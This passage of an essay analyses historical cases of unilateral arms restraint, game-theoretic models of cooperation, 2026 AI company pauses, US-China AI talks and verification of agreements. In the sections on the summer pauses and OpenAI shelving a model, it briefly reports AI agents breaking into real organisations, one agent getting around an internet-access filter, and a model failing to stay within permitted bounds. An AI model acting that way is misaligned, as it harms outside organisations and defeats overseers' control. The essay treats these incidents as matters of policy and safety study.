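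The pause lasted nearly three years without a treaty. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing as long as it gave notice. France, which had made no commitment to pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 1 September 1961, the Soviet Union began a series of more than 50 explosions in about two months, including the largest ever, at roughly 50 megatons. It had clearly been preparing while the talks went on. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but needed until April 1962 to start a new series in the atmosphere.

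This delayed the Americans by several months, which was manageable, but the damage to trust lasted much longer. When the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced a unilateral halt to testing in July 1985, officials in the Reagan administration remembered 1961 and were determined "never to be taken in again". Gorbachev promised to stop testing until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. He kept extending the halt, to 19 months in all, even though the United States carried out more than 20 tests in that time.

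Bidgood and Revill find several reasons for the American refusal. The United States was developing a new generation of nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had nearly finished modernising its own. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had completed their tests and wanted to keep the Americans from catching up. Some officials also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to hinder the Strategic Defense Initiative, and a Soviet document from 1986 suggests that limits on testing appealed to Moscow partly for this reason. The announcement also looked like propaganda, because Gorbachev had written privately to Reagan only a day before making it.

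The halt did have some effect. American and Soviet experts held six meetings on testing between July 1986 and July 1987, and in 1988 the two countries measured each other's explosions. In 1990, two treaties from the 1970s limiting the size of tests came into force. Bidgood and Revill think the halt helped bring this about, though Reagan had already been asking for better ways to check compliance with the treaties, so some of it might have happened anyway.

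In October 1991 Gorbachev tried again, halting Soviet nuclear tests for one year. This time members of the US Congress responded with a bill to stop American testing, which became law a year later. The offer was almost the same as in 1985, but the United States had completed most of its new weapons and no longer had much reason to fear the Soviet Union.

### Tactical nuclear weapons in 1991

The quickest response to unilateral restraint came in about a week. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its land-based short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same, but the US cuts did not depend on its response. Gorbachev then promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells and mines, remove similar weapons from Soviet ships, and take 503 long-range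 missiles off alert.

Bush had a practical reason to hurry. Hardliners had detained Gorbachev and tried to seize power in August, and the Americans worried about who controlled the Soviet weapons. A treaty would have taken years. Both governments also wanted to save money, and a Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's cuts would save 11 billion roubles.

Neither side gave up anything it badly needed. The US Navy already wanted nuclear cruise missiles off its surface ships, and Bush's national security adviser called one of the cancelled missiles "a terrible program". Gorbachev's advisers discussed scrapping all long-range nuclear bombers, which would have been a much greater sacrifice, but the defence minister, a former air force officer, refused.

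The two governments promised all this without agreeing on inspections, and no treaty has ever limited these weapons. American officials have since accused Russia of not carrying out everything it promised. The exchange was still a success, because both sides withdrew weapons that might have fallen into the wrong hands. But by then the Cold War was over and the Soviet Union had three months left, so we can learn little from it about what a confident rival would do.

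### Racing against nobody

A state can also hold back without its rival noticing or caring. In 1942 the German army gave up on building an atomic bomb in time for the war and left the work to a small research effort. The Germans were not trying to reassure anyone, and the Americans did not find out for more than two years. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an American mission that followed the Allied armies, read captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one.

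Many scientists had joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, because they feared a German one. The project did not slow down when it became clear that Germany had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left at the end of 1944, is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. The United States tested its first bomb seven months later, after Germany had surrendered. By then it had spent about $2 billion, it was still at war with Japan, and some of its leaders were thinking about the Soviet Union. Rotblat later recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had said as early as March 1944 that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

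The missile race of the late 1950s went much the same way. American leaders kept building after they learned how few intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union had, and by 1967 the United States had more than a thousand. Bad information therefore explains why these races started better than it explains why they continued. Once a programme is large, its staff and suppliers depend on it for jobs and contracts, and political leaders have other uses for the weapon, so proof that a rival has stopped may come too late to end the programme.

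### The neglect of molecular manufacturing

The United States also held back, in a way, from the technology that worried Drexler. In a letter that opens *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) says that molecular manufacturing, his later name for building with assemblers, became "a taboo subject for a decade" there. He blames popular stories about runaway "nanobots". Researchers working on coatings and small particles had adopted the word "nanotechnology" and did not want the public to associate them with such stories. According to Drexler, the founders of the government's National Nanotechnology Initiative therefore kept his idea out of their meetings, budget and website. The taboo weakened after his published debate with Smalley in 2003, and in 2006 a National Research Council committee called for experiments.

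He is not a neutral witness, but the lack of American funding is not in doubt. He says the European and Asian nanotechnology programmes were then at a similar level to the American one. His 1986 argument suggests that one of them should have moved ahead. As far as anyone knows, none did, and the most advanced experiments in 2026 come from a company in Canada, an American ally.

This is only weak evidence against Drexler's argument. No democracy banned anything, and American chemists went on developing useful tools such as folded DNA. Foreign governments may have ignored assemblers because they also agreed with Smalley. Above all, the technology was hard to develop. Suppose we were 80 per cent confident that rivals would take up a technology the United States neglected, and thought that even an eager rival would have a 70 per cent chance of producing nothing by now. Seeing no results from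 any rival should then lower our confidence only to about 74 per cent.

There is no evidence of a secret assembler programme. One is possible, since the Soviet germ-weapons programme stayed largely hidden for nearly two decades, but a government with working assemblers would by now have had plenty of opportunities to use them.

The episode does count against the stronger, common claim that if one country leaves a technology alone, another will certainly pick it up. Governments tend to copy what the leading country is funding. If the leader treats an idea as foolish, its rivals may too, at least until someone shows that it works.

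### Osgood's plan

The American psychologist Charles Osgood worked out a method for getting a rival to follow in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it GRIT, short for "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction". A state that uses it should:

1. Announce a series of small concessions in advance and explain that they are meant to reduce tension.
2. Make each one on schedule, whether or not the rival has responded, and in a form the rival can check.
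3. Invite the rival to respond, but let it choose how.
4. Make bigger concessions if it does respond.
5. Keep enough nuclear and conventional forces throughout to answer an attack.

The fifth rule keeps GRIT from being disarmament. Osgood thought nuclear weapons gave a state enough security to take small risks, and he wanted the state to resist firmly if its rival tried to exploit a concession.

President Kennedy came close to following this plan in June 1963. In a speech at American University in Washington, he praised the Russian people and said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and in August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning all tests except underground ones. The treaty was easier to reach because both sides had just completed large series of tests and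 the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them badly the previous autumn.

Gorbachev followed Osgood's second rule in 1985 by continuing to hold back without a response, but his timing and publicity made him look insincere. Bush was more successful in 1991. He sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him before going on television, and he offered many different concessions so the Soviet Union could choose which to match. Bidgood and Revill cannot tell whether Bush succeeded because of this approach or because the two men already trusted each other. They conclude that a rival will read such signals correctly only if a fair amount of trust already exists. This is a problem for Osgood's method, which he designed for governments that don't trust each other.

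### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied how cooperation can survive among self-interested players. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), he describes inviting experts to write computer programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. Fourteen people entered his first tournament and 62 entered the second. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It can never beat an opponent in a single match, but it won the tournaments because it cooperated profitably with so many other programs.

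We can use the same prisoner's dilemma as before to work out when tit-for-tat gives a rival reason to hold back. In each round, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4. Let *w* be the chance of another round. Against tit-for-tat, a state that always holds back can expect a total of 3/(1 − *w*). A state that always races gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for an expected total of 4 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Always holding back is at least as good as always racing if *w* is one half or more.

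The result changes if a single round can decide the contest. Suppose *w* is 0.9, and racing alone in the first round has a chance *q* of bringing permanent victory, worth 4 in every later round too. Always holding back is worth 30 and racing is worth 22 + 18*q*, so racing is better once *q* is above 44 per cent. Tit-for-tat can therefore sustain restraint on test explosions but still fail when rivals believe that the first to build superintelligence will win permanently.

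Tit-for-tat also does poorly when players make mistakes. If one player misreads a cooperative move as hostile and retaliates, the other retaliates in turn, and the retaliation continues until another mistake ends it. Over a long enough game, two tit-for-tat players who occasionally misread each other average 2.5 points a round instead of 3, however rare the misreadings are. A strategy that sometimes overlooks a hostile move does better.

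The test pauses of 1958 to 1963 look a little like tit-for-tat. Both sides stopped, the Soviet Union resumed, the United States resumed within two weeks, and then both gave up testing in the atmosphere. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric explosions, so each knew what it was responding to. Axelrod's programs also always knew their opponent's last move, but the two sides lacked that knowledge about biological weapons. The Soviet Union apparently doubted that the United States had stopped its programme. The United States could not see that the Soviet Union was expanding its own, so it had nothing definite to retaliate against and cooperated for years with a rival that was cheating.

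### How far the cases can take us

Bidgood and Revill's collection covers two more recent offers. In February 2019, as a treaty on medium-range missiles was collapsing, Russia said it would not deploy such missiles in any region unless the United States did so first. The United States, which accused Russia of already breaking the treaty, showed no interest in discussing the offer until early 2022, and Russia withdrew it in August 2025. In 2022 the United States promised not to test missiles that destroy satellites and scatter debris. Many countries supported this at the United Nations, but Russia and China responded negatively. Tong Zhao, one of the contributors, thinks both countries now resist even sensible proposals from Washington.

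| Who held back, and from what | Condition | What the rival did | How we know | Cost to the side that held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, nuclear tests, 1958 | Others stop too | Stopped within months; the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 | Tests are detectable | Small; the United States lost more |
| United States, atmospheric tests, 1963 | Others hold back too | Signed a treaty | Tests are detectable | Small |
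| United States, biological weapons, 1969 | None | Signed a treaty and secretly expanded its programme | Defectors, interviews and Yeltsin's admission | Two decades without a weapon its rival had |
| Soviet Union, nuclear tests, 1985 | None at first; a longer halt if the United States stopped | Carried out more than 20 tests | Public records | 19 months of testing |
| United States, tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | None | Announced similar cuts in about a week | Declarations, without agreed inspections | Weapons of doubtful use |
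| Soviet Union, nuclear tests, 1991 | None, for one year | Stopped in 1992 | Tests are detectable | Small |
| Russia, medium-range missiles, 2019 | The United States does not deploy them first | Did not take up the offer | Disputed | Probably small |
| United States, anti-satellite tests, 2022 | None | Russia and China made no similar promise | Public statements | One kind of test |

Rivals openly followed in four of these eight cases and did not follow in the other four, counting the Soviet response in 1969 as a failure to follow. Even if the eight were a random sample, the true rate at which rivals follow could easily be anywhere from about 16 to 84 per cent. The cases are not a random sample, and they are not independent, since Reagan's officials refused in 1985 partly because of what had happened in 1961.

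The choice of cases also matters, because researchers who study unilateral restraint look at occasions when a government announced it and miss weapons that both sides quietly left alone. Opponents of restraint have their own favourite examples. A passage in the Capital Research Center's *Deception & Misdirection* cites the 1930s, when Hitler took advantage of British trust, and argues that American restraint during the arms talks of the 1970s encouraged the Soviet Union to keep building. Neither example is absurd, but Hitler wanted a war, and a policy that fails against him may work against a government that is merely suspicious.

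The cases are better evidence of whether rivals follow than of what happens to a state when they don't. Nobody conquered the United States after 1969 or the Soviet Union after 1985, but both had thousands of nuclear weapons throughout. Drexler warns of a technology that would make such weapons useless, and no technology has yet done that.

Governments also prefer to give up weapons they don't much want, so these successes are a poor guide to harder cases. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons were unreliable, Bush's navy wanted nuclear missiles off its ships, and the Soviet Union usually stopped testing when it had just finished a series. Such weapons have few defenders at home, and the state loses little if its rival cheats. By contrast, Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb, which his advisers thought might be a thousand times as powerful as the atomic bomb.

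Giving up a nearly worthless weapon is also a poor way to convince a rival. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival sincerely wants to end a race. A sincere rival would certainly give up some weapon. If the weapon is so nearly worthless that an insincere rival would give it up 80 per cent of the time, seeing the gesture raises the estimate only to 45 per cent. If the weapon is so valuable that an insincere rival would give it up only 10 per cent of the time, the estimate rises to 87 per cent. A government that wants its rival to follow therefore has to give up something it would miss. No government in the eight cases gave up a weapon that it expected to decide a war.

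## Would the United States, China or their AI companies follow a rival that slowed down?

Governments have mostly given up weapons they could do without. Whether they would hold back from advanced AI depends on how badly they want it, and the United States and China may want different things from it. If a rival stopped, a country set on building superintelligence would have a reason to speed up, while one that mainly wants useful software in its factories and hospitals might carry on much as before.

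### What each country is after

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little good evidence that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence. He also thinks that Americans who insist such a race exists may help to bring it about.

China's published plans support his view. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 mostly promotes use of the technology, and aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Neither plan sets a date for superintelligence.

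The Chinese government also restrains companies when it dislikes the effects of their products. The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (July 2026) describes two of the largest companies preparing to switch off a popular feature before new rules take effect. The rules concern how people relate to chatbots and don't limit model capabilities, but a government worried about chatbots would probably also worry about a superintelligence it could not control.

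Chinese companies have stated more ambitious goals than the plans. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that his company's goal is artificial general intelligence. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, went further in September 2025 and called self-improving superintelligence the ultimate goal. Alibaba had promised earlier that year to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on computing and AI over three years. By comparison, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026 alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Alibaba's budget is only part of China's spending, but the difference is large enough to make an all-out Chinese sprint look unlikely.

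At a recent forum in Hong Kong, prominent Chinese experts rejected American calls to slow down. DonanımHaber's *Chinese experts oppose OpenAI and Anthropic's call to slow AI*, an article on a Turkish technology site, reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, put development above everything else. But Gao also wanted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals, the systems that worry Yudkowsky and Soares. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said that AI had already begun to improve itself, but he too preferred supervision to a slowdown.

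Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies do. An army can race for that advantage even if nobody builds a superintelligence.

American aims are also unclear. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. The White House wants dominance in AI, and President Trump told an Asia-Pacific summit in November 2026 that his country was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence". But his administration now uses that word for AI in general, so he could have meant either better chatbots or a machine smarter than any person.

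As far as outsiders know, neither government runs a single national project to build superintelligence in the strict sense. Companies in both countries are pursuing it, and their governments help them for the economic and military benefits along the way. Ó hÉigeartaigh is therefore probably right about the Chinese state, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because a company could build a superintelligence without its government having decided to race for one.

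If American companies stopped, Chinese companies would probably carry on, but more slowly than before, because they still learn a great deal from American models and are short of chips.

A Chinese government that never planned to build superintelligence might accept a ban on it without giving up much, so Washington would learn little about China's sincerity from the concession.

### How talk of a race can start one

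In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) worry that both describing AI as a race and actually racing encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely.

A security dilemma can begin with a public statement. If an American official announces that China is racing to superintelligence, and Congress responds with more money for AI, people in Beijing who want a bigger programme have a much stronger argument for one. Once they get it, the official's claim appears to have been true from the start.

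A little talk of a race may be enough to start one. In the stag hunt where holding back alone means conquest, a state must be about 92 per cent sure that its rival will hold back too, so a speech that lowers its confidence from 95 to 90 per cent would make it race. In the milder version, where the threshold is 50 per cent, the same speech would change nothing. Race talk is therefore most dangerous among people who already believe Drexler's warning.

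A particular claim about a rival may still be true. American officials were wrong about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s, but anyone who had warned of a huge secret Soviet germ-weapons programme in the 1970s would have been right. Liang and Wu would have pursued their goals even if Washington had said nothing. Officials who want to avoid starting a race can still say what a rival is doing, as long as they separate what they know about its programme from what they fear about its intentions.

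Calls to slow down can arouse as much suspicion as calls to race. In September 2026, China's Foreign Ministry rejected the American companies' appeals and warned against "spreading panic", according to the Chinese news site Guancha. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said scientific evidence and market conditions should determine the pace, rather than powerful people with interests at stake.

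Gong has a point, because a freeze at today's level would keep American companies ahead of Chinese ones. Reagan's officials likewise objected that Gorbachev's halt in nuclear testing would keep the Soviet Union ahead. An American offer would look more sincere if it let Chinese companies catch up somewhat first, but then the United States would lose the lead that many Americans think makes slowing down safe.

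### Anthropic drops a promise

Companies have tested restraint more often than governments have. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, Anthropic promised from 2023 to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

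Rivals had copied Anthropic's idea of a safety policy but not its unconditional promise to stop. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. After nearly two and a half years, Anthropic had moved closer to its rivals' position.

The new policy resembles Drexler's plan to use part of a comfortable lead for caution. Suppose two companies follow it and consider three months a significant lead. A company five months ahead can pause for two months before it has to start again. If the companies are level, neither will pause, however alarming their models are. Anthropic and OpenAI were level on one widely used index in early September 2026, so such a rule might fail in the kind of close race where developers are most tempted to cut corners.

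### The summer pauses

Both companies paused in the summer of 2026, but only after accidents. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model tries things and receives rewards for the results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

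Anthropic had discovered a similar problem with its own models, which had broken into real organisations during badly configured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The company stopped external hacking tests and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

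Two close rivals held back in the same summer, but we can't count either as following the other, because each was responding to its own accident. Their competitors kept releasing models. Musk's AI company brought out Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and DeepSeek released an experimental model nine days later.

These competitors gained very little. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and was still tied for first place four days later. If the length of the tasks that AI can handle doubles every four months, a company that stops for two weeks falls behind by about 9 per cent. A Chinese follower seven months behind would close only about one-fourteenth of the gap in that time. The summer's events show that a leading company can pause briefly without losing much ground, but they are little evidence of what would happen in a six-month pause.

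### What Altman matched

On 12 September Amodei asked for something more ambitious. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies.
2. The industry would coordinate how quickly it advances.
3. Governments would cooperate worldwide.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. According to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, a report by the Indian news agency ANI, Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", which does not commit him to anything.

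Altman's promise came within days and is the clearest example in 2026 of one company following another's lead. It also fits Osgood's method, since Anthropic made a limited concession without waiting for a response. But Altman matched a promise to let outsiders look at his company's work, which need not slow that work down much. Anthropic had not offered to slow down alone, so there was no slowdown for him to match.

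Coordinating the pace would be much harder. Companies that agree to release products more slowly may look like a cartel to competition authorities, so they would probably want the government's approval, and Trump has refused to slow AI down. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together. He said Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. A company can fix its own faulty product without joining an agreement, but such delays don't reduce the fear that a less careful rival will get ahead.

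The companies found it easier to agree on oversight. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, and a company could satisfy an auditor without slowing down.

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay saying that researchers would have to depart from the "default path" for people to stay in control. On 30 November Amodei and Altman both published essays calling for more caution. Warnings from so many rivals are evidence that they share a fear, which matters in a stag hunt, but the warnings are much weaker evidence of what each company would do if another actually stopped.

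### OpenAI shelves a model

OpenAI paused again in late September. During training on 20 September, one of its agents had got around a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question. The company stopped that training run and said it would also pause all other training, testing and operation involving tool use for its most capable models. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

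Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October, but in internal tests it did not reliably stay within what it was permitted to do.

There is no sign that rivals stopped in response. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and by the end of the month it led the index on which the two companies had been tied. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, though it restricted access at first. Anthropic must have trained Opus 5.5 well before OpenAI's pause, so the pause cannot explain the model's quality and at most delayed OpenAI's response to it.

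Shelving a model also differs from stopping research. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. A company can learn a lot from a model it keeps to itself, and its rivals cannot distil a model they cannot query. Holding back a release may therefore cost a company sales while protecting its technical lead.

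### Why a company's pause does not disarm its country

Suppose three American companies are nine, eight and seven months ahead of the best Chinese company. If the first pauses for three months while everyone else continues at the same pace, its own lead shrinks to six months, but the country's lead only falls to eight, because the second company is now in front. If all three pause for three months, the country's lead falls to six.

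A company that pauses also keeps its chips, staff and existing models, and the government can still use those models. None of the pauses in 2026 came close to disarming the United States.

A long pause by every American company, however, would amount to a national pause, even if the companies called it a commercial decision. Drexler's warning could apply if the pause lasted longer than the country's lead. This is a good reason for Amodei to ask for cooperation between governments as well as between companies.

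### What the two governments put in writing

In September 2026 both governments opposed a slowdown but were willing to talk about accidents. During trade talks in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's Vice Premier He Lifeng held their first conversation about AI, according to China's state broadcaster CCTV. Bessent had said beforehand that he was willing to discuss shared risks and expected the talks to cover both closed models and those anyone can download.

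President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington a few days later. The White House's fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. The dialogue's stated purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The fact sheet does not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what either side would have to tell the other.

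The Chinese government confirmed both the dialogue and the channel, but its account differs from the White House's on smaller matters. The White House said the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording", Mint reports, and it kept using "artificial intelligence".

The United States and China disagree more seriously about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. According to Xinhua's account of the same briefing, he also wanted to keep talking to the United States. China may see the dialogue as one part of a wider system of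 rules, while the Trump administration wants it partly as an alternative to such a system.

Bessent gave the fullest American account in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of them. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. But in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he warned that Americans "should harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.

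The United States kept competing while it prepared for the talks. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The United States had also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. China News Service reports that the Chinese spokeswoman Mao Ning, asked about the agreement, objected to "closed and exclusive small circles".

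### What came out of Shenzhen

China's official account of the Shenzhen meeting covers AI only briefly. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control.

Bessent made a more specific claim the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Centrum.cz's *An algorithm must not decide on life and death*, a Czech report, notes that the Chinese account includes no specific limits on military systems.

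An article on Centrum.cz also raises the question of what would count as human involvement. A commander might only have to approve a whole operation and could leave AI to choose hundreds of targets, which would hardly restrict an army. If the commander had to confirm every strike, the army would lose much of the speed that makes AI attractive. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed on a narrower rule, that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more operations, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how it would work.

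Trump was just as vague about limits on AI in general. He told NBC that he and Xi both thought it would be good to have at least minimal limits. When the interviewer asked what they were, he replied that the two leaders had not discussed definitions, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01. At the summit, he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. Both remarks are compatible with a limit too weak to slow anyone down.

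| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | An exchange of views on risks and benefits | The same, under the name "AI" |
| Incident channel | Agreed; "incident" undefined | Agreed |
| Human control | No major military operation without a person involved, according to Bessent | AI always under human control; no specific military limits |
| Wider rules | No global governance | The United Nations as the main channel |
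| Slowing development | Rejected | Rejected |

The officials were due to hold their own round of talks on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, but neither government appears to have published a result. The known results from November are therefore a shared sentence about human control and an American description of an unwritten military promise. The presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

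### Exchanging warnings and accepting limits

A channel for warnings can reduce the risk of retaliation even if both countries race as fast as before. Suppose one country's AI systems cause ten serious accidents in the other in a year, and each has a 2 per cent chance of provoking retaliation because the victim mistakes it for an attack. The chance of at least one retaliation that year is about 18 per cent. If quick warnings cut the risk from each accident to half a per cent, the yearly chance falls to about 5 per cent.

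But a government can only report incidents it knows about, and a hotline would have carried no warning during the week it took OpenAI to suspect its own agents of the Hugging Face attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country might qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, was thinking of more serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

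The victim also has to believe the warning, but a state that had attacked deliberately could use the channel to claim an accident. A state that reported a real accident would reveal something about its systems and their weaknesses, and Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects such information.

People have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. That hotline gave the two governments a quicker way to clear up misunderstandings in a crisis, but it did not limit either side's weapons, and the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew nearly tenfold over the next 23 years.

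Accepting a limit is much harder, because a state has to give up something it would otherwise do. In an AI arms race, the limit might be a cap on training, a delay before using a new model, or a ban on letting AI direct its own research. Neither government has accepted any of these. Bessent said that the military promise had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On that view, the United States can exchange warnings with China for years without finding out whether China would match a pause.

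Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He points out that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. That makes both countries reluctant to stop, the United States because its rival is so close and China because it is still behind. The channel could help build the trust that a later agreement would need, but it gives neither side a reason to stop first.

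## Could cheating be detected?

Neither the United States nor China has accepted a limit on AI, and either could reasonably refuse one if the other might cheat undetected. Drexler thought this problem was nearly impossible to solve, which is the main reason he gave up on a worldwide ban.

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler compares molecular assembly and advanced AI with nuclear weapons. A bomb needs certain isotopes of rare metals, so inspectors know what to look for. Reactors and missiles are fairly large, so a force small enough to escape inspection can't be very strong. But a dangerous replicator would be microscopic, and AI software is intangible. Drexler asks how anyone could be sure that a laboratory somewhere, or in the long run "some hacker in a basement", was not about to make a breakthrough. He thinks inspections could work only if each side's experts were constantly inside the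 other's laboratories.

He worried that dangerous work might fit in a very small space, and that its last step might be so quick that an inspector's accurate report could be out of date within a week.

Gubrud gives a reason to doubt the first worry, at least for the early stages. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* he argues that no small team could develop assemblers in the near term, and that a serious effort would cost billions of dollars. A state would find it hard to hide so many specialists and so much equipment. But even if the equipment were found, its purpose might not be clear. The Ottawa researchers place carbon atoms with a modified scanning tunnelling microscope, and physicists use such microscopes for many harmless experiments.

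Once somebody had a working assembler, the next laboratory could be the size of a thumb, so Drexler's worry would be fully justified. Inspectors would therefore have to find an assembler programme before it succeeded.

### Knowing what a machine cannot do

Inspections also threaten legitimate secrets. Drexler's notes suggest a partial way round this, by separating four levels of knowledge about a device:

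1. what it cannot do
2. what it can do
3. what it is
4. how to make it

His example is a plastic box. A quick look might convince you that it can't fly or shoot bullets, and a demonstration would show that it works as a cordless telephone. You could open it and trace the circuits to learn what it is and what its limits are, but you still might not know how to make one.

Drexler wanted to use this distinction for active shields. Rivals who built a shield together would need to know mainly what it could and couldn't do, and only a little about what it was. They wouldn't have to teach each other how to make the parts. Several groups could also build separate components, so that no group could make the whole system alone.

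The idea works best for machines with a fixed purpose, such as telephones, and much less well for an assembler that could be reprogrammed for other work.

With AI, the third and fourth levels are also much closer together. Somebody who can copy all of a trained model's files already has the model, whereas tracing a telephone's circuits still leaves the work of building a telephone. An inspector therefore needs a way to test a model without seeing its files, and much recent work on checking AI agreements is about finding one.

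### Searching for very small machines

Altmann's size limits avoid most of these difficulties because an inspector only needs to measure a robot to check them. Since his ban on very small robots also covered civilians, a robot below the limit would be evidence of a violation unless it had one of the few permitted uses.

But the inspectors would have to find the robot first. A crate one metre on each side could hold a million robots one centimetre across. An army has many crates, and opening them all would expose most of its secrets.

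Altmann's rules would work best against weapons that an army has to mass-produce, test outdoors and train soldiers to use, because each activity gives outsiders another chance to notice. Assemblers might allow a few machines to produce a weapon in large numbers shortly before an attack, and the rules would work worst against a weapon made that way.

### Why AI is easier to see

Software is intangible, as Drexler said, but training the most capable AI takes a great deal of hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Such work is so expensive and needs so many specialised parts that a state would struggle to hide all of it.

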